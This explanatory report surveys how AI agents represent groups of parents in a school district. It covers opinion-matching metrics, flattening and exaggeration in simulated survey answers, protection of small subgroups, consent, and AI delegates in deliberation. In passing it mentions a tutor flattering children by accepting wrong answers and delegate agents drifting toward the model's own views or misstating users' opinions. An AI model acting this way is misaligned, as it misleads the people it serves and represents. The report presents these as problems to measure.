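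Before each release, the district can run the same tests on the old and new versions and report the results separately for each group's preferences. Suppose the old tutor accepts a child's wrong answer in 10 of 200 conversations and the new one does so in 30. The district should keep the old version, even if parents rate the new one more highly. When an update passes, the district could release it to a few classes first. It could also compare those classes with the rest to detect the tutor's influence on parents' opinions.

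Restoring an old copy of the agent's memory can bring back information that the district has promised to delete. If a parent withdrew a comment on 3 February and the district restores the copy from 20 January, the comment returns. The district needs a separate list of withdrawals to apply after every rollback.

Parents' feedback on a faulty version also remains after the rollback. If the district labels each rating with the version that produced the reply, it can leave the faulty version's ratings out of the next update.

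## Whether the agent represents the whole group

A new version of the district's agent can pass every test for errors and flattery and still fail to represent some parents. Suppose the agent attends a meeting on behalf of parents who can't come, and someone asks whether the tutor should show a worked solution once a child is stuck. The agent says no every time it is asked. Seven in ten parents would say the same, so the agent gives the group's most common answer, but the school board would never learn from the agent that 300 parents disagree.

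### Scoring the match

The simplest score is accuracy on the top answer, the share of questions where the agent's most frequent answer is also the group's. This score can rank agents badly. On the question about worked solutions, 70% of the parents said no. An agent that says no every time passes this question and one that says no 49% of the time fails, although 49% is closer to 70%.

Total variation distance takes every answer into account:

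distance = ½ × Σ |h − m|

Here h is the share of the group that gives an answer, m is the share of the agent's replies that give it, and the sum covers all possible answers. For the agent that always says no, the distance is ½ × (|0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0|), or 0.3, so 30% of its replies would have to change to match the group. For the agent that says no 49% of the time, the distance is 0.21.

Many papers use Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the agent never gives an answer that some parents gave. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by separately comparing the parents' answers and the agent's answers with the average of the two, then taking the mean of the results. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1, and the agent that always says no scores 0.17. The same agent's Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square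 root of the divergence, is 0.41, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which measure they report and which logarithm base they used.

Neither measure accounts for how close answers are to each other. If every parent answers "a great deal", an agent that always answers "a fair amount" gets the same total variation distance as one that always answers "not at all". In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how far the agent's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's, as Suh and colleagues later did. The 2023 paper's dataset, OpinionQA, is the collection of US survey questions used in several experiments described earlier.

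The distance can also be small when the model never gives one of the subgroup's answers. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a subgroup that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model that predicted 60%, 30% and 10% would have the same distance and include all three answers. The district should therefore list the answers its agent never gives and how many parents gave each one.

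### When errors cancel out

All of these scores can be perfect for the group as a whole while the agent is badly wrong about the people in it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with the case, mentioned earlier, of two equal subgroups whose preferences a model swaps:

| | People who favour the option | Model's replies in favour | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subgroup | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
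| Second subgroup | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The distance for each subgroup is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|), or 0.6. Overall, half the people (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) and half the model's replies (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) favour the option, so the errors cancel out. This case is hypothetical, but an agent that reversed the preferences of evening workers and other parents could lead the board to set up a homework line for the wrong families.

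The district can find such errors only by scoring each subgroup separately, and the overall score depends on how it combines the results. Suppose the agent is exactly right about group A and has a distance of 0.6 for group B. The average is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, if every parent counts equally, and 0.3 if both groups count equally. Only the error for the worst-served subgroup, 0.6, shows how badly the agent has misjudged group B. An error of 0.6 for the 30 or so parents who want explanations in Somali would add less than 0.02 to the average over all parents.

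Real tests show a similar pattern. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, simulated people came within about four points of the real figure for approval of President Trump, but errors for small subgroups reached 30 points. Verasight is a survey company, so it has an interest in the result. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and also found weaknesses on subgroups.

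Even separate scores for each group can miss a change in the difference between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another want worked solutions, an agent that reports 50% for both erases the difference, and one that reports 70% and 30% doubles it. Both agents have a total variation distance of 0.1 for each group. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) measures this change directly for countries, using three prompting methods, four models and two kinds of survey. The method that ordinary matching scores favoured most often erased the most difference between countries in all eight combinations of model and survey. A district that picked its agent by total variation distance alone could also choose one that erases differences between its groups.

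### Narrower answers than the members give

Flattening means that a model asked to speak as a group gives a narrower range of answers than the group's members do. Santurkar and colleagues found an early case in 2023 using OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They gave the questions to nine models and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer.

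One of the nine models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. To check whether it was simply wrong about people, the researchers made an exaggerated copy of each political group's answers, in which nearly everyone gave the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model resembled the exaggerated liberals and moderates more than the real ones. For instance, it put about 99% of its probability on approving of President Biden. Comparing only the most common answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats.

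Santurkar and colleagues then told the models which of 22 groups to speak for on 500 contentious questions. They tried three wordings of the instruction and kept the best one for each question, which favoured the models. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the models that had matched some groups better than others still did.

Wang and colleagues, whose 2023 tests showed GPT-4 imitating outsiders' ideas of blind people, also measured how varied the answers were. For each question, they collected 100 answers from people with a given identity and 100 from each of four models answering as such a person. For nearly every identity, the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly all of the measures. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three points. That figure is less certain because people placed their own answers on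 the scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. But measures based on the wording of the answers also showed less variety among the models' answers.

The models often described being non-binary as the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from a person who uses both "he" and "they". The models' answers described a real problem but left out that people in the group differ over it.

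Wang and colleagues blame training that rewards the more likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the usual training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often people write each thing. Later tuning probably contributes, since text-davinci-003 had also been trained on human feedback. If so, preference tuning could improve an AI tutor's replies while making it worse at reporting disagreement.

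### Tests on newer models

Newer models still narrow the range of opinion within a group, and they also exaggerate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on a US social survey and a survey of values in 63 countries, and measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains.

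Suppose half the parents in a group work in the evening, and 60% of them want worked solutions, compared with 40% of the other parents. Working hours then explain 4% of the variation in what parents want, because the variance between the two halves is 0.01 and the total variance is 0.25. If an agent reports 90% and 10% instead, working hours appear to explain 64% of the variation, although the overall share of parents who want worked solutions is still 50%.

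Chen and colleagues found gaps of about that size. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest. Anyone using the models to find which group felt most strongly about an issue would have picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

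Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, used more recent models. They gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to US surveys and compared the answers. In this table, 1 is the human level:

| Model | Spread of opinion within a party | Gap between the parties | Correlation between unrelated opinions |
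|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 0.83 to 0.91 | 1.39 to 1.84 | 1.58 to 2.36 |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 0.56 to 0.63 | 1.56 to 1.76 | 2.04 to 3.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.41 | 2.23 | 4.65 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did worst on all three, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the model was tested on only one of the three surveys. It also generated all the answers for each person at once, which may have made them more consistent with one another.

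The last column matters to the district because it concerns which opinions go together. Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, the parents from the Polis example, between them held all four combinations of views on worked solutions and on keeping a record of a child's questions. An agent that assumes everyone who wants solutions also wants a record would leave out two of the parents, even if it got the total for each question right.

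Detailed profiles don't prevent flattening either. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*) gave GPT-4.1 the demographic details of 1,271 Baltimore residents and each one's answers to 258 earlier survey questions. They registered the model's predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them, so the model couldn't have remembered the results. The model predicted fairly well which questions would get high or low answers on average (a rank correlation of 0.71). But its answers varied less than the residents' (an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10), and it predicted poorly which questions would divide people (a correlation of 0.31).

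GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, so a newer model might do better, but the district shouldn't count on it. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave a Lithuanian survey about work to 47 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They scored how closely each model's answers, and the links between those answers, resembled those of real employees. The newest model scored clearly below an earlier one in five of ten product lines and clearly above in none. The score covers much more than flattening, and the study used only 263 employees in one country, but it gives no sign that general progress in language models is fixing the problem.

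### How small the groups should be

Dividing the parents into smaller groups can remove some errors. Everyone in group A wants hints only, and nobody in group B does. A forecast that 70% of parents want hints only is right for the district as a whole, but its total variation distance is 0.3 for group A and 0.7 for group B. Separate forecasts for the two groups would remove both errors. If the parents in group B disagree about something else, the district could divide them again.

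Dividing the group further, though, leaves fewer people to learn from in each subgroup. If the district surveys 300 parents at random and divides them by two opinion groups, three home languages and four stages of school, it gets 24 subgroups of about 12 parents each. Earlier sections covered the margins of error for groups this small. CommunityBench also showed that models know less about small communities.

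Small groups also make the agent harder to test. If parents in a subgroup are evenly split and the agent reports this correctly, a sample of 12 will still differ from the agent's answer by 0.11 on average, compared with about 0.02 for all 300 parents. Noise most affects the error for the worst-served subgroup, because that error is the largest of 24 noisy numbers. Even with a perfect agent, there is about a 60% chance that the answer for at least one subgroup would appear to be wrong by 0.33 or more, and the district could spend months correcting an error that doesn't exist.

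The subgroups at greatest risk are often too small to test. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which examined how models use demographic details about simulated respondents, left out many comparisons involving small groups and combinations of attributes. It cautions that flattening may be worse for those groups than its results show.

A sensible compromise is to use the smallest group that has enough data. Chen and colleagues did this with a simple table, which predicted each person's answer to be the most common one among people with the same demographic details. When there were too few such people, the table used a broader category. No language model predicted individuals' answers better than the table. On the US survey, the table was right 59% of the time, and the best models tied with it. On the survey of values, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% for models asked for a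 single answer.

The district could build such a table from its own votes in an afternoon. It could hold back some parents' answers and check whether each finer division predicts those answers better than the broader one. It should also include questions on which the groups agree, because an agent that predicts a difference where none exists is stereotyping.

### Adding variety to the answers

The district could try to widen the range of answers by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, the answers became nonsense before they were as varied as people's, except on a measure that counted unusual strings of words.

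Randomness also produces the wrong kind of variety, because it makes each simulated person's answers less consistent. Real people differ from one another, but each mostly gives the same answer when asked again. In one of the surveys that Bang and colleagues used, people changed sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases when asked again ten days later. With higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse or invented life stories, the simulated people based on Qwen changed sides in 15% to 18% of cases. If a district surveyed such agents twice, some would change sides even though the parents they represent had not.

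Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting traits. The software randomly chose how closely each person followed politics, how much they cared about each of six values, and on which issues they disagreed with their party. It then adjusted the answers to match published survey totals for each party. With Qwen, the simulated people changed sides in 7.4% of cases. On every survey, with both Qwen and Gemma, this method reproduced the links between people's opinions better than the other methods did at the same level of consistency. It was still less accurate than a second sample of real people. With GPT-6.1 Sol the results were mixed, and another method did better once both had the party totals.

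The district can use the parents' votes instead of inventing traits. It could draw 50 voting records, remove the names, give each record to a separate copy of the agent and collect the answers. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) supports this approach. In its study of attitudes to retirement, agents given people's survey answers varied more on all four scales than agents given only demographics. But the Baltimore profiles also contained people's own answers, and the predictions based on them were still too uniform. The copies would probably reflect more of the parents' range of opinion than a single agent would, but not all of it.

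Some methods choose simulated people to match a group's overall totals. *Prompts to Proxies*, by Wang and colleagues, does this by weighting personas. Very different sets of people can produce the same totals, so the simulated group can match them well and still have some subgroups' preferences reversed.

Training on the full range of answers is another option. In the Baltimore study, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the previous year's survey made it better at ranking questions by how much they would divide people, raising its score from 0.31 to 0.44, but it still underestimated how much people would disagree. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) gives two example questions from a values survey on which its own trained method recovered more of the spread in answers than several alternatives.

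### Reporting the split

An agent can also state the disagreement directly. Chen and colleagues asked each model either for one answer per person or for the probability of every answer. On the US survey, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real totals was 0.06 to 0.09 with single answers and 0.01 to 0.02 with probabilities. The improvement was larger on the survey of values, except for the smallest model, which mostly failed to follow the format.

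But asking for probabilities didn't stop the models from exaggerating differences between groups. On the US survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated them slightly more than it did when giving single answers. A model can evidently predict roughly how a whole population divides and still be wrong about who is on each side.

When parents have voted on a question, the agent can give their vote counts and the date of the vote, so the district shouldn't ask a model to estimate the split. The model's estimate is useful only for questions nobody has voted on, and the agent should label it as an estimate.

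Reporting the split suits a delegate that informs the board, but a tutor still has to pick one kind of reply.

### Protecting the worst-served subgroup

The district could choose the reply that does best for whichever subgroup it serves worst. Suppose parents rate two styles of tutoring from 0 to 100:

| Style | Group A | Group B | Average over all parents | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints only | 95 | 30 | 75.5 | 30 |
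| Hints, then a worked solution | 65 | 85 | 71 | 65 |

The hints-only style has the highest average rating, but the rule for the worst-served subgroup selects the second style, because no group rates it below 65. Developers can build the same rule into training by adjusting the model to raise the lowest group's score instead of the average. Wu and Bodhwani cite MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, as an example of work towards this goal.

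The rule gives small subgroups a lot of power. If 12 parents rate hints only at 40 and the second style at 20, the lowest score for the second style falls to 20 and the rule switches back to hints only. Those 12 ratings, which may be mostly noise, would then determine the style for 1,000 parents. The district could apply the rule only to subgroups above a certain size, but then smaller subgroups, which may need the protection most, would lose it. Everyone also has to use the rating scale the same way, or a group could get its way by giving low scores.

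An agent can serve the worst-off subgroup well and still describe the whole group inaccurately. Wu and Bodhwani warn that improving the worst group's result doesn't necessarily preserve the full range of disagreement, and they ask developers to say whether a system estimates opinion or deliberately reweights it. If the agent told the board that parents favour the second style, it would be presenting the district's choice as the parents' opinion. If the agent is meant to be a delegate, the district could instead apply the rule to errors and choose the version with the smallest distance for its worst-served subgroup.

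### Review by members

Members can notice omissions that don't show up in a score. CoVal's core rubric, for example, left out criteria that some people wanted, yet it predicted the crowd's choices as well as the full version did. *Necessary for What?* argues that researchers should work with the groups concerned to study which errors matter and to whom. That is a reason to ask members, but the paper doesn't test whether asking them improves an agent.

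The clearest support comes from the non-binary participants in Wang and colleagues' study, whose own accounts included the differences that the models had left out. The Michigan interviewees who corrected GPT-4's claims also found errors, but they were checking a summary, and an agent also says things that aren't in any summary.

The district could test the agent itself by having it write ten statements of what parents in group B want and mixing them with ten written by those parents. Other parents in the group would mark the statements that fit their own view, without knowing who wrote them. If 80% mark at least one of the parents' statements but only 55% mark at least one of the agent's, the agent is probably missing some opinions.

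### Prediction is not authorisation

The agent could pass all these tests, predict the parents' votes almost perfectly, and still have no right to speak for them. A stranger who guesses people's opinions correctly doesn't become their representative, and voters can authorise a representative who often disagrees with them.

Wang and colleagues connect this objection to a history of people speaking for others. Caretakers and relatives of autistic people have often campaigned for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. Those spokespeople were also wrong about what the group wanted, but Wang and colleagues think the concern would remain even if models overcame their technical faults. They cite Geddes's warning that once prediction is easy, letting people decide for themselves will start to look wasteful.

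Pew's Courtney Kennedy made a related argument in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), a local news report. Kennedy said Pew doesn't simulate public opinion with AI because polling is about what people are thinking and experiencing. The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* adds that decision makers use surveys to listen to the people their decisions affect, and that simulated respondents could weaken this connection. A parent who answers a survey can also raise something the board hadn't thought of, or change their mind after hearing the reasons for a policy, while an agent built on last September's votes can only provide a guess about either.

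The objection is strongest against an agent that replaces parents who could have spoken, and weaker where their views would otherwise go unheard. Parents who work in the evening already miss the meetings, and an accurate account of their views may serve them better than none. Wang and colleagues also accept some uses that supplement people's participation without replacing it. The tutor needs less authority than the delegate, because its authority can come from the school board's decision to provide it and it isn't presented as expressing anyone's opinion.

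Asking parents for permission can make the district's agent less representative. If 90% of group A and half of group B authorise the agent, it will represent 630 parents in A and 150 in B. Group B would then make up 19% of the parents it represents, but 30% of all parents. An agent that uses only the views of those who agreed would understate support for worked solutions. One that predicts everyone's views would be more accurate, but 220 parents would not have agreed to it.

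The agent can avoid choosing between them by telling the board that it speaks for 780 parents and how their views divide, then separately giving the September vote for the whole district as information about the rest. The permission should state which subjects it covers and when it ends, and parents should be able to withdraw it before a meeting and speak for themselves.

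## Agents that speak for people in shared decisions

Suppose the school board wants to divide a homework budget between the AI tutor and a staffed evening phone line, and parents who can't attend the meeting send agents to argue for them. In the main experiments with such agents, each agent represents one person, real or simulated, so the results apply to an agent for a whole group only by analogy.

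### From interview to decision

Anthis and colleagues call their delegates pluralistic agents. Each agent interviews its person privately before the discussion, so that other people's opinions don't influence the answers. It asks how the person would divide the money, then asks two follow-up questions. A mother who gets home at nine might say most of the budget should go to the phone line, because her son needs someone to talk to.

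Her agent then joins a text chat with four others, all under aliases, and each sends one message per round. After every round, another model, the Policy Writer, drafts a budget with a short reason for each figure. The agents argue about the draft in the next round, and the final draft is the group's decision.

The agent's instructions forbid it from inventing opinions for the mother or accepting a proposal on her behalf, though it can say what she would probably accept. It can change its position if another agent disproves her reasons. If the phone line would close at eight, her agent might argue for later hours or drop the demand altogether.

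### What gave simulated people more influence

In an early test by Anthis and colleagues, agents representing simulated people held 1,000 discussions to write policies for swarms of AI agents. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest round allowed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of other groups' policies. Much of the apparent success came from everyone wanting similar things, such as human approval for certain actions, which 916 of the policies required.

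The researchers therefore switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. They ran 5,947 simulated deliberations and randomly varied each agent's base model, its place in the speaking order and its person's instructions. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one the agent's person wanted. If the mother wants 80% for the phone line and 20% for the tutor, and the group decides on 60% and 40%, the match is 80 out of 100.

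Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later in the round or stated their person's preferred figures. Asking for more than the person wanted also helped, but not as much as stating the true figures. Arguing with logic instead of emotion made no significant difference. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large had the least, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were about equal.

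The researchers repeated the experiment with five Gemini models and reported the size of each effect:

| Difference | Gain in match with the person's budget |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group, compared with having none | 6.2 points |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | About 3.4 points |
| Lowest cooperativeness instead of highest | About 3.1 points |
| Stating the person's figures | 2.5 points |
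| Asking for more than the person's figures | 2.1 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | About 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

The figures for length and cooperativeness are the average effect of one step multiplied by the full range. If the two effects add together, a person with a long-winded, stubborn agent gains about 6.5 points over someone with a terse, agreeable one, which is as much as people gained from having an agent at all.

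These results may depend on the Policy Writer, which was always Gemini 3.6 Flash. A different model might give less weight to long messages or to whoever spoke last. The people were simulated, and a language model produced their preferred budgets.

### How 746 people rated the process

Anthis and colleagues then asked 746 people in the US to try three ways of dividing an AI safety budget, each on a different topic. In Direct Discussion, the participant joined the chat with four AI agents playing other people. In Pluralistic Agents, an agent interviewed the participant and spoke for them. In Single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

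On a scale of 1 to 10, participants gave Direct Discussion an average of 7.6, Pluralistic Agents 6.9 and Single AI 6.1. The researchers also report that Pluralistic Agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between Single AI and Direct Discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% matches the results of a satisfaction questionnaire that participants answered after each process. The other measures give different shares:

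| Measure | Pluralistic Agents above Single AI | Direct Discussion above Single AI | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Final comparison of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The middle columns are standardised effect sizes, so results on different scales can be compared. The average ratings of 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 come from the final comparison, and the share calculated directly from them is about 53% (0.8 of 1.5 points).

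These percentages don't measure how accurately the agents represented people or whether the budgets were good. They also don't compare agents with a meeting of people, since the other speakers in Direct Discussion were AI agents. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, about half preferred that and half preferred being represented. The difference in fairness between Direct Discussion and Pluralistic Agents was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a modest advantage for Direct Discussion.

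Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". People may value speaking for themselves. If so, more accurate agents wouldn't close the gap.

Another participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents more strongly preferred Pluralistic Agents to Direct Discussion. This is a problem for designers, because the stubbornness that people like in their own agent also gives that agent more influence over everyone else.

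Deliberation can also change people's minds. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 points after Direct Discussion and 13.9 after Pluralistic Agents. The study doesn't show how much of this change came from good arguments and how much from people answering slightly differently the second time.

### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents can join debates without a new interview each time. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it rates its memory as sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, can propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the proposed statements.

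The site chooses a winner by the Schulze voting method, which picks the statement that beats every other head to head, if there is one. If the results form a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, the method sets aside the narrowest wins until one statement is unbeaten. For the district's tutor, the hints-only style would win no matter how many other styles someone added, because 700 of the 1,000 parents rank it first. The method avoids the reversal that Borda count produced, but it doesn't help group B.

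Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others on ten debates. Two language models judged which statements the participants would recognise as their own and how easily a policymaker could act on them. The site's winning statements beat those from a single model call in 62% of one judge's comparisons and 93% of the other's. But they were vague, and the judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

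They conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly actionable. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two judges disagreed about the specific statements. One judge preferred them to the ordinary single-call version in 26% of comparisons, and the other did in 87%.

Users can edit anything an agent writes for them, and the site then recalculates the result. But of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. Those who asked for changes often wanted to soften a claim, for instance by changing "essential" to "supporting". A correction can update the agent's memory for future debates, but it doesn't fix similar opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere, so an active agent can leave many errors uncorrected.

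In a later account, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys say they first treated revision as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important part. They also warn that the interview can shape the opinion it is meant to record. For example, a parent may lean towards banning social media for under-15s if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should control what teenagers do online.

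### Drift towards the model's own views

When an agent knows little about its person's views on a topic, the opinions it writes may reflect the model's own tendencies instead. Low and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the opinions in each debate were, with 1 as the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

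Using a wider range of models may not solve this. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on various models, produced equally similar opinions (0.747). Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions either. Interviewing users about the topic seems more promising, but only 33 of the opinions came from interviews, and users who chose to be interviewed may have had more unusual views to begin with.

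Agents' positions can also drift during a discussion. The 2025 paper *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* had agents with Republican, Democratic and neutral personas debate one another. Republican agents changed their positions more than Democratic ones, possibly because the models' training data contained more Democratic views. Announcing the concluding remarks moved the Republican agents towards Democratic positions; without the announcement, they kept moving to the right. DeepSeek-R1 mostly failed to take on the personas, and its agents expressed similar attitudes whatever their assigned party.

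An agent can be right to change its position, since a good representative should respond to a good argument. The district could show the mother the argument that changed her agent's position and ask whether it changes hers. If parents regularly say no, the agents are changing position too easily.

### Training a model to stand in for a person

The agents on Habermolt and in the budget experiments get their positions through prompts. Jarrett and colleagues instead trained models on examples of how people respond to a draft. Their data came from 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a mediating model drafted a consensus statement, each person wrote a critique, and the model revised the statement.

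The researchers fine-tuned two Chinchilla models, with 1 billion and 30 billion weights, to write the critiques. They then replaced the critiques of people who weren't in the training data with model-written ones and had the mediator revise the statement again. People's predicted agreement with the final statement fell significantly when the critiques came from models that hadn't been fine-tuned, but little or not at all when they came from the fine-tuned models.

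In one example, a person accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model made the same point, while the smaller one agreed with the draft.

The researchers also had another model compare the revised statements. In this comparison, replacing just one person's critique had about the same effect whichever model wrote the replacement, probably because the mediator tends to ignore unusual critiques. A poor representative can therefore pass a test based on outcomes if the mediator would have ignored the real person too. For the same reason, an accurate agent for the Somali-speaking parents might have no effect on the board's decision.

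The results are also limited because the base models are old, people still wrote all the opinions, and a small model estimated their agreement instead of the people reporting it themselves. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives to simulate decisions before real people make them, and don't propose that the representatives replace human accountability.

### Better models and more attentive users

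A parent could also lose influence because someone else has a better agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes an office market in which AI agents bought and sold goods for employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 people took part in December 2025. Stronger models negotiated better prices, and people with weaker agents didn't notice they were losing out. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also reports that larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, as both buyers and sellers.

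In a price negotiation, one side's gain is the other's loss, so these results may exaggerate what would happen in a policy discussion. In the budget experiment, the choice of Gemini model mattered less than the instructions.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between inequality in who can get an agent, in how good the agents are, and in how many each person can use. The number of agents matters in a shared decision because, as Low and Duys point out, someone could send several to sway the result.

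The time a person can spend with their agent also affects the outcome. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) tested agents in seven negotiation games. Payouts were 13.7% higher on average when the user took part throughout, and 7.0% higher when the user was only consulted at the start. A user who was present but gave no useful information made no difference. The mother who gets home at nine, one of the people the district's agents are meant to help, could lose about half of this benefit because she can't follow the meeting.

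More user involvement doesn't always help, though. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated with an AI that could advise, coach or act for them. The AI's proposals created more total value than people's own, but people who received them as advice often changed or ignored them. Delegating avoided this, and the results suggest it left people better off. Involvement probably helps when users give the agent new information and hurts when they block a good offer.

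### If each agent stood for a group

An agent that speaks for a group would need a weight in the decision. Suppose parents in group A, who make up 70% of all parents, want on average to spend 80% of the homework budget on the tutor, and parents in group B, the other 30%, want to spend 30%. If each group sends one agent and the Policy Writer gives them equal weight, the tutor gets 55%. If it counts every parent equally, the tutor gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30, or 65%. The district has to choose a rule and give the Policy Writer the size of each group. Sending seven agents for group A and three for group B would have a similar effect, but then organisers could gain extra agents by dividing a group on paper.

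Disagreement within a group makes compromise harder. Group B's average of 30% could come from 180 parents who want 10% and 120 who want 60%. An agent that argues for 30% is then arguing for something no parent wants, and agreeing to 50% would move it closer to the 120 and further from the 180. A group's agent also lacks the single set of reasons that an individual's agent can use to decide what to give up. Besides reporting the split, it should bring any compromise back to the parents for a vote. The rule against accepting proposals is therefore even more useful for a group's agent than for an individual's.

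Someone also has to write the shared agent's instructions. One person can tell their own agent to be stubborn, but if an organiser tells an agent for 300 parents to be stubborn, many of them may not want that. Correcting a shared agent also affects everyone it speaks for. On Habermolt, a user who edits an opinion changes only what the agent said for them, but one parent's edit to a shared agent would change what it said for 299 others. The group could vote on the instructions and require several members to approve each edit.

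### Speaking limits and equal agents

Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns, such as ten, to use at any point, but they haven't tested this. In their experiments, each agent already had one message per round and longer messages still had more influence, so the district would need to limit words as well as turns. It could also change the speaking order every round and give the Policy Writer everyone's preferred figures in the same format. These steps wouldn't remove a stubborn agent's advantage, but the district could give every agent the same instructions about when to compromise.

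Another untested suggestion is for small committees to draft proposals that other committees then revise. This would let more people take part, but minorities could lose influence. If the district randomly assigned parents to committees of five, group B, which makes up 30% of parents, would have a majority in only about 16% of the committees. If each committee passed on only its majority view, group B would lose almost half its share of influence at the first stage.

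*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews two proposals for addressing the inequality that arises when some people's agents use more capable models than others'. One is to give everyone a basic agent service, and the other is to use credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar ability. The paper suggests that a solution won't come easily, but notes that agents could also reduce some existing inequalities, such as the power of online platforms over their users.

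The simplest option for the district is to give every parent the same model. All the agents would share that model's biases, but the Habermolt results suggest that a mixture of models might not produce more varied opinions. Using one model, with an interview on each topic, therefore seems better.

The district should also run the same discussion several times with different speaking orders and drafting models. If the phone line's share of the budget ranges from 30% to 50% depending on who speaks last, the board should ask the parents to vote on the figure.

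## Separate agents and shared rules

The school board needs one homework budget because it can spend each dollar only once, but many of the tutor's rules could differ from family to family. The district could give group A's children a tutor that offers only hints and group B's children a tutor that shows worked solutions, and both groups would get what they voted for. Fragmentation begins when the two tutors follow incompatible rules on a matter that needs a single rule.

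### Sorting the tutor's rules

Some differences between agents are harmless because they affect only the people who asked for them, as tone and language usually do. Others affect outsiders who had no vote. There are also matters where one rule has to hold for everyone, either because it works only if everyone follows it or because it protects people whatever their group prefers. Five possible rules for the tutor sort like this:

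| Rule | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain homework in Somali to children who speak it at home | Harmless variation | No other child's homework changes |
| Show a worked solution on ungraded practice | Harmless variation | The help affects only the child who is practising |
| Tell the teacher when a child keeps getting stuck | Affects outsiders | Teachers have to read the messages, which takes time from other children |
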